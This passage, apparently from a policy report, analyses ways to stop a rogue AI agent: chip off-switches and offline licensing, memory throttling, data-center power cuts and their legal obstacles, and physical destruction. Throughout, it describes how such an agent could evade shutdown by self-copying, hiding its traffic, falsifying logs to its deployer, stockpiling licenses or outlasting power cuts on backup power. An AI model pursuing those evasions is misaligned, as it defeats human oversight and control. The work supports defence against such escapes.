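The strongest objection to relying on isolation is that responders may not know what to isolate. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an AI system through its internet address. This could work if the system has reached only a few data centers, but they warn that finding copies spread across home computers or hijacked machines might be "effectively impossible".

Machines infected with the Conficker worm contacted researchers' servers every day, yet a year later estimates of their number still ranged from 5 to 13 million. An AI agent would have no reason to report in. It could also send its traffic through other people's machines, so that tracing its address would lead to the wrong building.

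Copies of large models are somewhat easier to find than copies of small ones. A frontier model may need specialized hardware, which few buildings have. Moving its weights also produces a large transfer that a network operator could notice, although Air and colleagues note that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. A smaller model such as Qwen3.6-27B can run on a high-end consumer graphics card.

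## Off-switches built into AI chips

An off-switch built into AI chips could stop a copy of a model even if nobody knew where it was running. The chip would work only while it held a valid license, and the license would expire after a set amount of use. The issuer could stop the chip by not renewing the license. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip checks the license itself and can work between renewals without a connection to the issuer.

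Offline licensing is a dead-man's control. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that it has to be, because no "off" command can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it and kept it off the internet.

Responders need only a list of the chips they still trust to let the other chips' licenses lapse, whereas they have to find every copy of an agent to cut it off from the network. But a license covers everything that runs on a chip. If responders can't tell which chips in a data center an agent is using, they have to withhold licenses from all of them and stop the other customers' work too. They also can't stop a small model on a home graphics card unless manufacturers build the switch into those cards.

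### From random number to blocked logic

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. It operates in six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authorizer, which could be a regulator or a group of governments.
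3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
5. If the license is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block halts its logic.

The random number prevents an owner from using a license twice, because the block requires a different number next time. Each number is 128 bits long. Even after tens of trillions of licenses, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

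The signature prevents owners from writing their own licenses. The chip holds a public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so an attacker who takes the chip apart won't find a key for signing licenses.

### Why thousands of blocks are harder to defeat than one

Petrie's design favors the defender, because an attacker has to bypass thousands of blocks without damaging the logic beside them. In computer security, an attacker usually needs to find only one way in. If each circuit edit bypassed one block and left the chip working 99% of the time, a chip with 1,000 blocks would survive all the edits about one time in 23,000. The attacker would have to repeat the process for each chip, and Petrie's main aim is to stop people from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

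The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the transistor count.

The one-in-23,000 figure assumes the edits succeed or fail independently. A flaw in the random number generator or the signature method would be a common-cause failure, opening every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. That block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each monthly license would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, the owner might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 to forge a license. At one guess a second, trying all 34 million combinations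 would take about a year.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that defenses against physical attack take up extra space. Attackers can, for example, infer secrets from a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage so that a check gives the wrong result. The chip has room for larger blocks, since blocks five times the size would add only about 2.5%, but they would take more work to design and test.

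The strength of the defense also depends on the attacker. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid licensing to look mainly for software flaws, while a well-funded criminal group could also attack the circuits physically. A government laboratory could edit individual chips, but editing thousands would be impractical. A government would do better to insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then contain it. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

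An AI agent could not cut into a chip by itself, but it could try to trick the authorizer into issuing licenses or to steal the signing key. Extra blocks would not protect against either.

### Firmware licenses and the 1% limit

A simpler version might work on chips people already own. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposes adding the license check to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. Each license is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip records the serial number so nobody can reuse the license, counts down the cycles and halts at zero.

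Petrie estimated that it would take about three months to build a proof of concept and six to build a sturdier version, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary features. The chip rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed, and it can block a return to an older version that lacks the license check.

An attacker has far fewer parts to defeat in the firmware version. Someone with physical access could tamper with the wires that carry the cycle count, or restore an old copy of the memory that lists used licenses. Permanent memory would prevent the second attack, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each license uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licenses that last about 18 days each to run for five years.

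According to Ansari, RAND's version of offline licensing slows a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires, rather than halting it completely. At that speed, 10,000 unlicensed chips could still do the work of 100 licensed ones, which may be enough to run a capable model. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

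### Slowing a chip down gradually

Responders who are unsure whether an agent is dangerous may want something milder than a shutdown. In July 2026, a Princeton team proposed hardware that would slow AI work by a chosen amount (Ma and Forzani, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*). It would restrict the chip's memory instead of its calculating circuits, because AI models constantly move data in and out of memory.

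They tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data center chip. Running a language model has two phases. The chip first reads the whole prompt and then writes the answer piece by piece. The team simulated the main calculation in each phase and cut one memory resource at a time. The most severe settings gave these results:

| Restriction | Speed lost while reading the prompt | Speed lost while writing the answer |
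|---|---|---|
| Shared cache (fast on-chip memory) cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache replies at one-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| One-eighth of the normal access to each core's local memory | 63% | 17% |
| Cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |

A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long. No single restriction slows both phases much, so a throttle for AI agents would need at least two restrictions. Simulations based on the dimensions of three real models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, showed similar patterns.

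Each restriction would add at most about 10,700 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), which is very few for a chip this size. After a cut, the three restrictions that slow prompt reading took between about 5,000 and 80,000 clock cycles to settle. At the A100's speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani give 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake, but either time would be fast enough.

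The team also ran six ordinary programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing. The memory restrictions mostly slowed these much less than the AI work, though limiting local memory slowed one program considerably. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. A data center could therefore use memory restrictions to throttle a suspicious model while other work on the same chips continued, if real chips behave like the simulated one.

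Slowing the model could allow time for a full stop. Suppose an agent is 20 minutes from causing serious harm, and the only full stop available takes 40 minutes. If when the harm occurs depends entirely on how fast the model runs, slowing it fivefold stretches the 20 minutes to 100, so the stop finishes in time. Slowing the model helps much less if the agent needs to send only one more command, or if it can spread its work over five times as many chips.

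Ma and Forzani assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the chip's hardware. They leave open what would trigger the throttle. One option is a detector on the chip, but building one would require a much better understanding of how models work. The other is a signed command from outside, but that would make the throttle fail-open. A designer could avoid this by having the throttle engage whenever a license expires.

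### How license length limits a rogue system

After the authorizer stops renewing a chip's license, a rogue system can keep running on the chip until the current license runs out. Petrie's 2024 paper gives an example license of 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which lasts about 8.2 days at 1.41 billion cycles a second. If responders decide to stop the chip just after it starts a new license, they have to wait the full 8.2 days. An owner who has saved ten licenses could keep the chip running for 82 more days. Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before the authorizer issues more.

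Shorter licenses stop a rogue system sooner but leave less time to repair a broken connection. In this example, each renewal brings the allowance back up to its full length:

| Full allowance | Time between renewals | Outage that every chip can survive | Longest run after renewals stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 23 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days |
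| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days |

The last two columns rise together because the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal. If a hospital's chips can keep running for six days without the authorizer, they can also run a rogue agent for six days after the authorizer refuses permission.

With a one-day allowance, every chip in the scheme stops within a day of the cutoff, whether the agent is running copies of itself on one chip or on 13,000. But a day is a long time in an emergency, so the chip switch is better suited to ending a long outbreak than to preventing the first harm.

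Very short licenses would also mean more work for the authorizer, because every block needs its own. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion licenses at every renewal. If the chips renewed every five minutes, the authorizer would have to issue about 33 million licenses a second, unless designers found a way for one signature to cover many blocks.

### What exists now and what would take years

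Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related ways to govern AI and rated how close each one is to use. These are the ratings for the ones most relevant to stopping a system:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies suspending accounts; export controls; inspections of data centers |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Software that checks a chip's location; a registry of chips; tools based on the security features of current chips |
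| Needs research and development | Off-switches built into chips; remote disablement; license limits enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Chips that run a large training job only if several parties sign; limits on connections between chips, built into the chips themselves |

Everything in the first row works without a new chip. Ansari puts remote disablement in the third row for technical reasons but calls it politically speculative. The ratings are based on published work, so they would not reflect a secret prototype. The Princeton proposal appeared three months later, but it is supported by a simulation, which does not change the assessment much.

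In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include offline licensing in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. They too concede that some of the mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies started in January 2027, the switch would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie proposes starting with firmware to address this delay. The firmware and hardware versions could use the same licenses and approval process, so the authorizer could gain experience while engineers designed the new chips.

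Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Governments could require owners to install the new firmware, or make installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. These measures would not work on smugglers, who have no warranty to lose and can leave the old firmware in place.

Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had an off-switch, the older chips would provide an eighth of the total after two and a half years and about 4% after four. Their small share would be a serious obstacle for someone trying to train a frontier model in secret, but it would do less to stop an agent that needs only a few chips to run.

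### Stolen keys and mistaken shutdowns

Anyone who steals the authorizer's signing key can issue unlimited licenses, which defeats every block that relies on that key. Petrie recommends dividing control among several organizations. If five hold keys and a license needs three signatures, a thief has to steal three keys, and the chips keep working if two are lost. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but losing one key would permanently disable every chip. Backup copies of the keys reduce that risk but give thieves more copies to steal.

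Recovering from a theft would be difficult because the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit, so the authorizer cannot replace it on existing chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft unlocks only part of the supply. An update can give the firmware version a new key, but a thief would have no reason to install it.

A licensing system could also shut down chips that nobody meant to stop. If the authorizer's computers failed, or attackers kept them offline for longer than the licenses lasted, chips everywhere would halt. In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip also loses its allowance when it loses power, so a data center recovering from a blackout would need new licenses before it could do any work. The operators could not request them if the blackout had also disabled the network.

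Petrie responds by proposing licenses that last for days and backup ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Carrying them by hand is realistic because each chip sends only about 10 kilobytes to request its licenses, so the requests from 100,000 chips would fit on a memory stick. An authorizer could also stagger expiry dates so that a short failure affected only some of the chips. For a hospital, slowing the chips might be safer than halting them completely, though its software would probably be useless at 1% of normal speed.

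### Who would hold the switch

A country that buys chips with an off-switch gives whoever controls the licenses power over its economy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Most other countries already depend on foreign computers or chips. Ansari considers this objection to off-switches political and doubts that better engineering can remove it.

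One proposal is to give several governments a say. The chips would need a license signed by some number of those governments, and the more signatures required, the easier it would be to stop the chips. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing, but if only three must sign, it takes three governments refusing to do so. Countries outside the group would still have no say. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out a detailed design for sharing this authority.

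*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a narrower use, in which governments license chips only if the risks become serious enough or the owners are less trusted. Less trusted owners would also have the strongest reason to buy chips without a switch.

China has objected to built-in off-switches since at least July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia said it did not. The following month, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that such controls would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

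Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but a shutdown mechanism does give attackers a new target, and buyers abroad may choose a competitor's chips to avoid it. Reber's criticism applies most strongly to a secret control with a single point of failure. Petrie's design could be public, and several organizations could share the keys, but foreign buyers would still have to trust those organizations.

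### The chip-security bills in Congress

Congress is considering ways to track chips, which is less drastic than switching them off. Smuggling is the main reason. Gomes reports that one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, such as regular check-ins with a server to confirm their location, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A later draft would also accept facility inspections or statements from the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

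The industry has given mixed messages about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about this. On November 30, the company announced that firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

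By early December, the Chip Security Act was close to joining the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding it and two related measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Of the two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law as of December 4.

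China's government had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its suspicion of tracking is understandable, because a chip that regularly proves its location to a server already has some of the parts that a licensing system needs. Ansari describes region locking, a proposal to disable any chip that could not prove where it was. The accounts of the Chip Security Act mention only tracking and monitoring, so a chip that stopped reporting its location could apparently keep running.

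## Cutting the power to a data center

Every AI chip stops without electricity, including the older and smuggled chips that a licensing system would miss. But companies build data centers to keep running when the grid fails, so if a utility disconnects one, its generators usually start. To stop the computers, someone has to disable the generators too, or cut the power between the batteries and the racks that hold the computers.

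### From the grid to the racks

Electricity reaches the chips in a large data center in five stages:

1. A high-voltage line brings it to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage.
2. The site's switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches, connects the building to the grid or to its own generators.
3. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) passes the electricity on and keeps a bank of batteries charged.
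4. Smaller breakers distribute it to the racks.
5. Power supplies in the racks convert it to the low-voltage current that chips use.

When the grid fails, a data center's batteries take over at once. They only have to last through a short disturbance or until a generator starts, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's grid. Some sites have large uninterruptible power supplies that each serve 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, while others have many small ones in the racks. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts.

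The effect of opening a breaker depends on where it is. The run times below are typical for a site with large UPS units.

| Which breaker someone opens | What it disconnects | How long the computers keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's breaker at the substation | The site, and any neighbors on the same line | A day or more, on generators |
| The main breaker in the site's switchgear | The site only | A day or more, on generators |
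| The generators' breakers, with the grid already off | The last supply that can recharge the batteries | Minutes |
| The breakers between the UPS and the racks | One section of the computer hall | They stop at once |
| A single rack's breaker | One rack | They stop at once |

The last two rows assume that responders open every feed. Many servers have two power supplies on separate feeds, so they keep running if only one breaker opens. If the racks contain their own batteries, the computers run for a few more minutes after every feed is cut.

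Batteries last longer when they supply fewer machines. If a battery bank lasts 5 minutes at full load, it lasts at least 50 minutes at a tenth of the load. An agent that could switch off the other machines on its UPS might keep running for most of an hour after the power is cut.

Some computers restart by themselves when the power returns. Electricians commonly padlock an open breaker so that nobody can close it while they work, and the same precaution would help here. It would also prevent an agent that had broken into the building's control system from closing the breaker remotely.

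### The operator's emergency power-off

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit. It disconnects the computers from the UPS, isolates the batteries and usually turns off the cooling. Firefighters need it because a UPS can keep cables live after the utility has disconnected the building.

A data center's power-off button is much closer to a true off switch than anything the utility controls. Colgan and colleagues' six-rung ladder puts shutdown by the data center's operator at rung 4 and disconnection from the grid at rung 6. The operator can also open the breakers for just a few racks, while the utility can disconnect only the whole site.

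In April 2007, a computer technician in a dispute with his employer broke the glass over an emergency power-off button at California's grid operator and shut down much of its data center. The grid kept working, but the operator's computers lost contact with the electricity market. He stopped the machines in seconds, without a password or anyone's agreement, and some data center owners dislike these buttons because they make that possible. The US electrical code lets designers leave them out if they meet other requirements. A button that covers one room also does little at a campus with dozens of rooms.

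### Data centers that lost the grid and kept running

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and its recent grid faults show how well backup power works.

On July 10, 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line. Equipment on the line tried repeatedly to restore power, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Many data centers count such dips and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment, out of about 1,500 megawatts in all. According to NERC, the sites that counted dips stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand, and most of the demand did not return for hours.

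In summer 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* reports that data centers had to rely on diesel generators. The BayNet quotes Virginia's environment department as saying they ran on backup power for "several days". An agent in one of those buildings would have had that long to copy itself elsewhere. Officials waiting for the generators to run dry would also have had to stop the fuel deliveries.

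The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of demand made the voltage jump, and data centers using another 1,099 megawatts disconnected in response. Total demand on PJM's grid, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of nearly 4%.

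A grid has to match generation to demand at every moment. When a large user disconnects, voltage and frequency rise, and either can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the system back within limits in nine minutes. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the voltage disturbances reached Chicago.

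A grid of this size could easily handle the loss of one 100-megawatt data center, but disconnecting a whole region's data centers at once could be dangerous. Suppose responders had to disconnect 6,000 megawatts, well over the July total. Doing this in four steps of 1,500 megawatts, ten minutes apart, would let operators adjust generation between steps, and the last group would be disconnected after half an hour. Responders would also need to reconnect the sites gradually.

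New rules will probably make data centers less likely to leave the grid by accident, but they would not give anyone a way to turn off the computers. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for computing sites by the end of the year. PJM expects that requirements for data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances will follow in 2027.

### When a power cut would help

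Colgan and colleagues argue that a power cut would be most useful in a middle range of emergencies. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In a minor one, an earlier rung would probably be enough. The middle range involves a moderately dangerous AI system that runs on identifiable machines and whose software no developer can shut down. The danger would justify cutting the power, but not everyone would be willing to ignore the law.

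Colgan and colleagues use the example of a rogue cyber agent running in a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space and power for their own machines. The agent feeds its deployer falsified logs, collects payments disguised as consulting fees from its victims, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. But the building's operator has access to the breakers and can cut power to the agent's machines.

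If the landlord cooperates, cutting the power is easy, and other tenants can keep theirs. If the landlord refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order. They call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail today, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They cite two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

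The problems make one another worse. A judge will want evidence that the agent is dangerous and that it is in a particular building, but the falsified logs hide both facts. If officials then obtain an order that binds only the utility, the building's generators will start, and the officials will have to go back to court for an order against the building's operator. It would be better to request both orders at the start.

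### Why officials could not lawfully act fast enough

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut an AI system's power. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site. They were also written for nearby dangers, whereas an agent in one building can harm people thousands of miles away.

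Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve the customers in their area. They can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay, usually after written notice, or one whose wiring is dangerous. These grounds may not cover a customer whose computers are attacking hospitals, so a utility that disconnected it at an official's informal request could face an expensive lawsuit.

The closest federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department give orders during electricity shortages. The department has traditionally used it to keep generators running. Since January 2026, some orders have also let grid operators tell large users to switch to their own backup generators. Hoplamazian counted six such authorizations between May and late July for the grid operators PJM and Southwest Power Pool. Neither had used this authority by then, though PJM once warned data centers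 to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports another order in October.

These orders would take a rogue agent's data center off the grid, but the agent would keep running. They do show that a grid operator can alert many data centers at once and expect them to act within 15 minutes. An AI emergency would need the same arrangement, but with an instruction to shut down.

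PJM also proposed a registry of large users and a power to switch those without their own generation to backup or make them cut demand during emergencies. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan, apparently this one, to make data centers bear more responsibility in shortages. Even a rule meant only to prevent blackouts has been hard to adopt.

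A 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary emergency powers when the president declares that the grid faces a threat such as a cyberattack. Officials might try to use these powers against the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example because it has broken into utilities. Their legal argument for doing so would be much weaker if an agent had attacked only hospitals.

Emergency legal powers could speed up a shutdown, but they may be too narrow or too slow. Many American building codes allow a local official to have a building's utilities disconnected when there is an immediate hazard to life or property. These codes are about dangerous buildings, though, and a court may not accept that a sound building is a hazard because of what its computers do elsewhere. A judge can also issue a temporary order within hours, before hearing the other side. Even a few hours may be too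 long, since the agents in Palisade Research's tests could copy themselves to another machine within an hour.

Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This seems right for electricity, since a valid order to a utility achieves very little if nobody at the data center is prepared to disable the generators.

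### The Texas disconnection law

Texas has gone further than most states in requiring data centers to have equipment that can disconnect them. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that use 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that operators have to black out customers. The state's grid operator can also order some large sites to reduce demand or use their backup generators before blackouts begin.

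A Texas law lets grid operators disconnect a data center before they disconnect homes. The legislature wrote it to protect the electricity supply, though some commentators have called it a kill switch. In February 2021, a winter storm caused a shortage that left millions of Texans without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Data centers have since added greatly to demand.

When the grid has plenty of power, the Texas law gives nobody permission to cut off a data center because of a dangerous AI system, although the switch would still work. The law also treats backup generators as part of the solution, since a data center running on its own generators leaves more electricity for everyone else. Data center operators say they had not expected to use their generators to help the grid meet demand, according to *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers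 are changing strategy*.

The 75-megawatt threshold is also far above the power one agent needs. A modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips can run a frontier model and uses about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred American homes. A 75-megawatt site could power about 500 such racks. The law would not cover a small colocation building where an agent runs on a single rack.

Texas could adapt the law fairly easily by adding a second lawful trigger, such as a court order, and requiring a lock that keeps the generators from starting. Requiring the lock would need care, because a hospital or emergency call center may depend on computers in the same building.

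### Why one site is rarely enough

Frontier models already run in several data centers at once, as *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes. When one site fails, software redirects its requests to the others. Suppose a developer serves a model from ten equal sites, each working at 80% of capacity. If responders shut down two of them, the other eight could still handle every request, so service would decline only after a third shutdown.

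The program that runs an agent's loop, called the harness, may also be in a different building from the model. Turning off the machine that runs the harness stops that agent unless someone has set up a replacement elsewhere, but turning off one of the model's ten sites would probably not even interrupt the agent.

Cutting the power to a data center stops a training run more easily than it stops a model already in use. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, often at one site, and it halts if they lose power. The developer can restart it from the last saved copy, so the power has to stay off or someone has to secure that copy. Serving a model takes far fewer chips, so a smaller site can take over.

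The effect on other customers is another reason to hesitate before cutting power to a whole building. If an agent uses two 130-kilowatt racks in a 30-megawatt colocation building, it accounts for less than 1% of the electricity. Shutting down the building would also cut off the customers using the other 99%, which might include a pharmacy's prescription system or a city's emergency dispatch. Responders can avoid this by opening only the breakers for those two racks, but they have to know which racks the agent is using.

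Lost revenue also gives companies a reason to resist a shutdown. Scientific American cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would lose about $3 million a day without power. A company might accept that loss to stop a proven danger, but it would probably fight an order based on suspicion.

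### Data centers with their own power plants

A utility cannot cut power to a data center that makes its own electricity. Large users now have difficulty getting access to the grid (Wiseman and McHale, *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, 2026), and some developers have responded by building gas turbines or fuel cells on site. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that would rely mainly on such power, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts (Axios, *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, 2026).

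These sites still depend on a fuel supply. Closing a gas pipeline's valve would eventually stop the turbines, but a site may also have diesel in its tanks. Axios reports that a Virginia data center lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators. It appears to be Vantage Data Centers' site in Sterling, whose permit allows eight gas turbines and more than fifty diesel generators. When residents complained about the pollution, the head of Virginia's environment department replied that the department had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions", according to Northern Virginia Magazine. Although the complaint was about air quality, the reply suggests that few officials have direct power over on-site generators.

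Governments have more influence before a plant is built. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Axios reports that the decision could contribute to a years-long delay. An official with the same authority could instead approve a pipeline on the condition that the site install a valve that someone outside the company can close.

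The federal government has so far tended to protect data centers' power supplies. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Scientific American, the department argued that shutting down the power source for Colossus 2, a large xAI data center, would threaten AI innovation and national security. The government could take a different position about a rogue AI, but any company fighting a shutdown order could cite the department's argument in court.

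### Can anyone hide a gigawatt?

The best argument for using electricity as a point of control is that large supplies are hard to hide and slow to move. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) cites the head of a power company, who says a gigawatt data center uses as much power as a city the size of Boston. Half of that demand can disappear and return every few seconds, with the worst swings during training, when all the chips work in unison. A utility would notice a customer like that. The owner could not move the data center's substation overnight, whereas someone can copy a model's weights to another country in minutes or hours.

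Utilities can also ask customers what they use electricity for. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of cryptocurrency mining equipment, and it can charge customers differently if they connect for another purpose and turn out to be mining. The European Union requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use each year. Similar rules for AI could give officials a list of sites, owners and emergency contacts before they need it. A 50-kilowatt threshold would cover a site with a single 130-kilowatt rack, but also many ordinary businesses.

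Power bills would be most useful for enforcing a limit on large training runs, or for finding the few places that could run thousands of copies of a frontier model. They do not show whether a site is running a dangerous agent, a video service or a bank. They would also be of little help against an agent in a rented rack, which would hardly change the building's total demand.

Before a utility connects a large data center, regulators could require the owner to show that someone can shut off selected racks, keep the generators from starting and confirm that the computers have stopped. An annual test on one section of the building would reveal hidden faults without stopping every customer's work. The owner would have a strong reason to comply, because the data center can't earn money without a power connection. The requirement would also have to cover sites with their own power plants, or it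 would give developers another reason to leave the grid.

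## Physical destruction and other last resorts

If a data center's owner refuses to shut it down and nobody else can reach the breakers, a government could still bomb the building. An explosion wrecks the chips as well as cutting their power, so nobody can restart them later. But it doesn't destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere, so it can't be relied on to stop the model the way a destruct charge stops a single rocket.

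### What survives the loss of a data center

Two accidental fires and a recent war show the effects of losing a data center. On March 10, 2021, fire destroyed SBG2, a five-story data center in Strasbourg owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud. A hundred firefighters needed six hours to control it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud's data center fire*. The fire also gutted four of the twelve rooms in a neighboring data center, and staff had to switch off two more data centers on the same site.

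The OVHcloud fire took about 3.6 million websites offline. The travel company Kiwi.com kept operating because its database also ran at other locations (ScyllaDB's *Kiwi.com nonstop operations with Scylla even through the OVHcloud fire* (2021)). Many other customers were back within days, but the blogger Vivian Voss writes that some websites never returned because their only copy had burned.

South Korea's government had far fewer copies elsewhere. On September 26, 2025, a fire at its data center in Daejeon took 709 computer systems offline, 96 of which were destroyed. None of the 96 had a backup server ready to take over, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The fire also destroyed a shared drive with 858 terabytes of officials' work files, which had no backup.

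Three days after the fire, the South Korean government expected restoring the 96 systems to take up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that the government had restored 238 of the 709 systems by October 11 and about 450 by October 23.

In the third case, the damage was deliberate. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near another in Bahrain damaged its infrastructure (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the strikes disrupted services including banking and payments.

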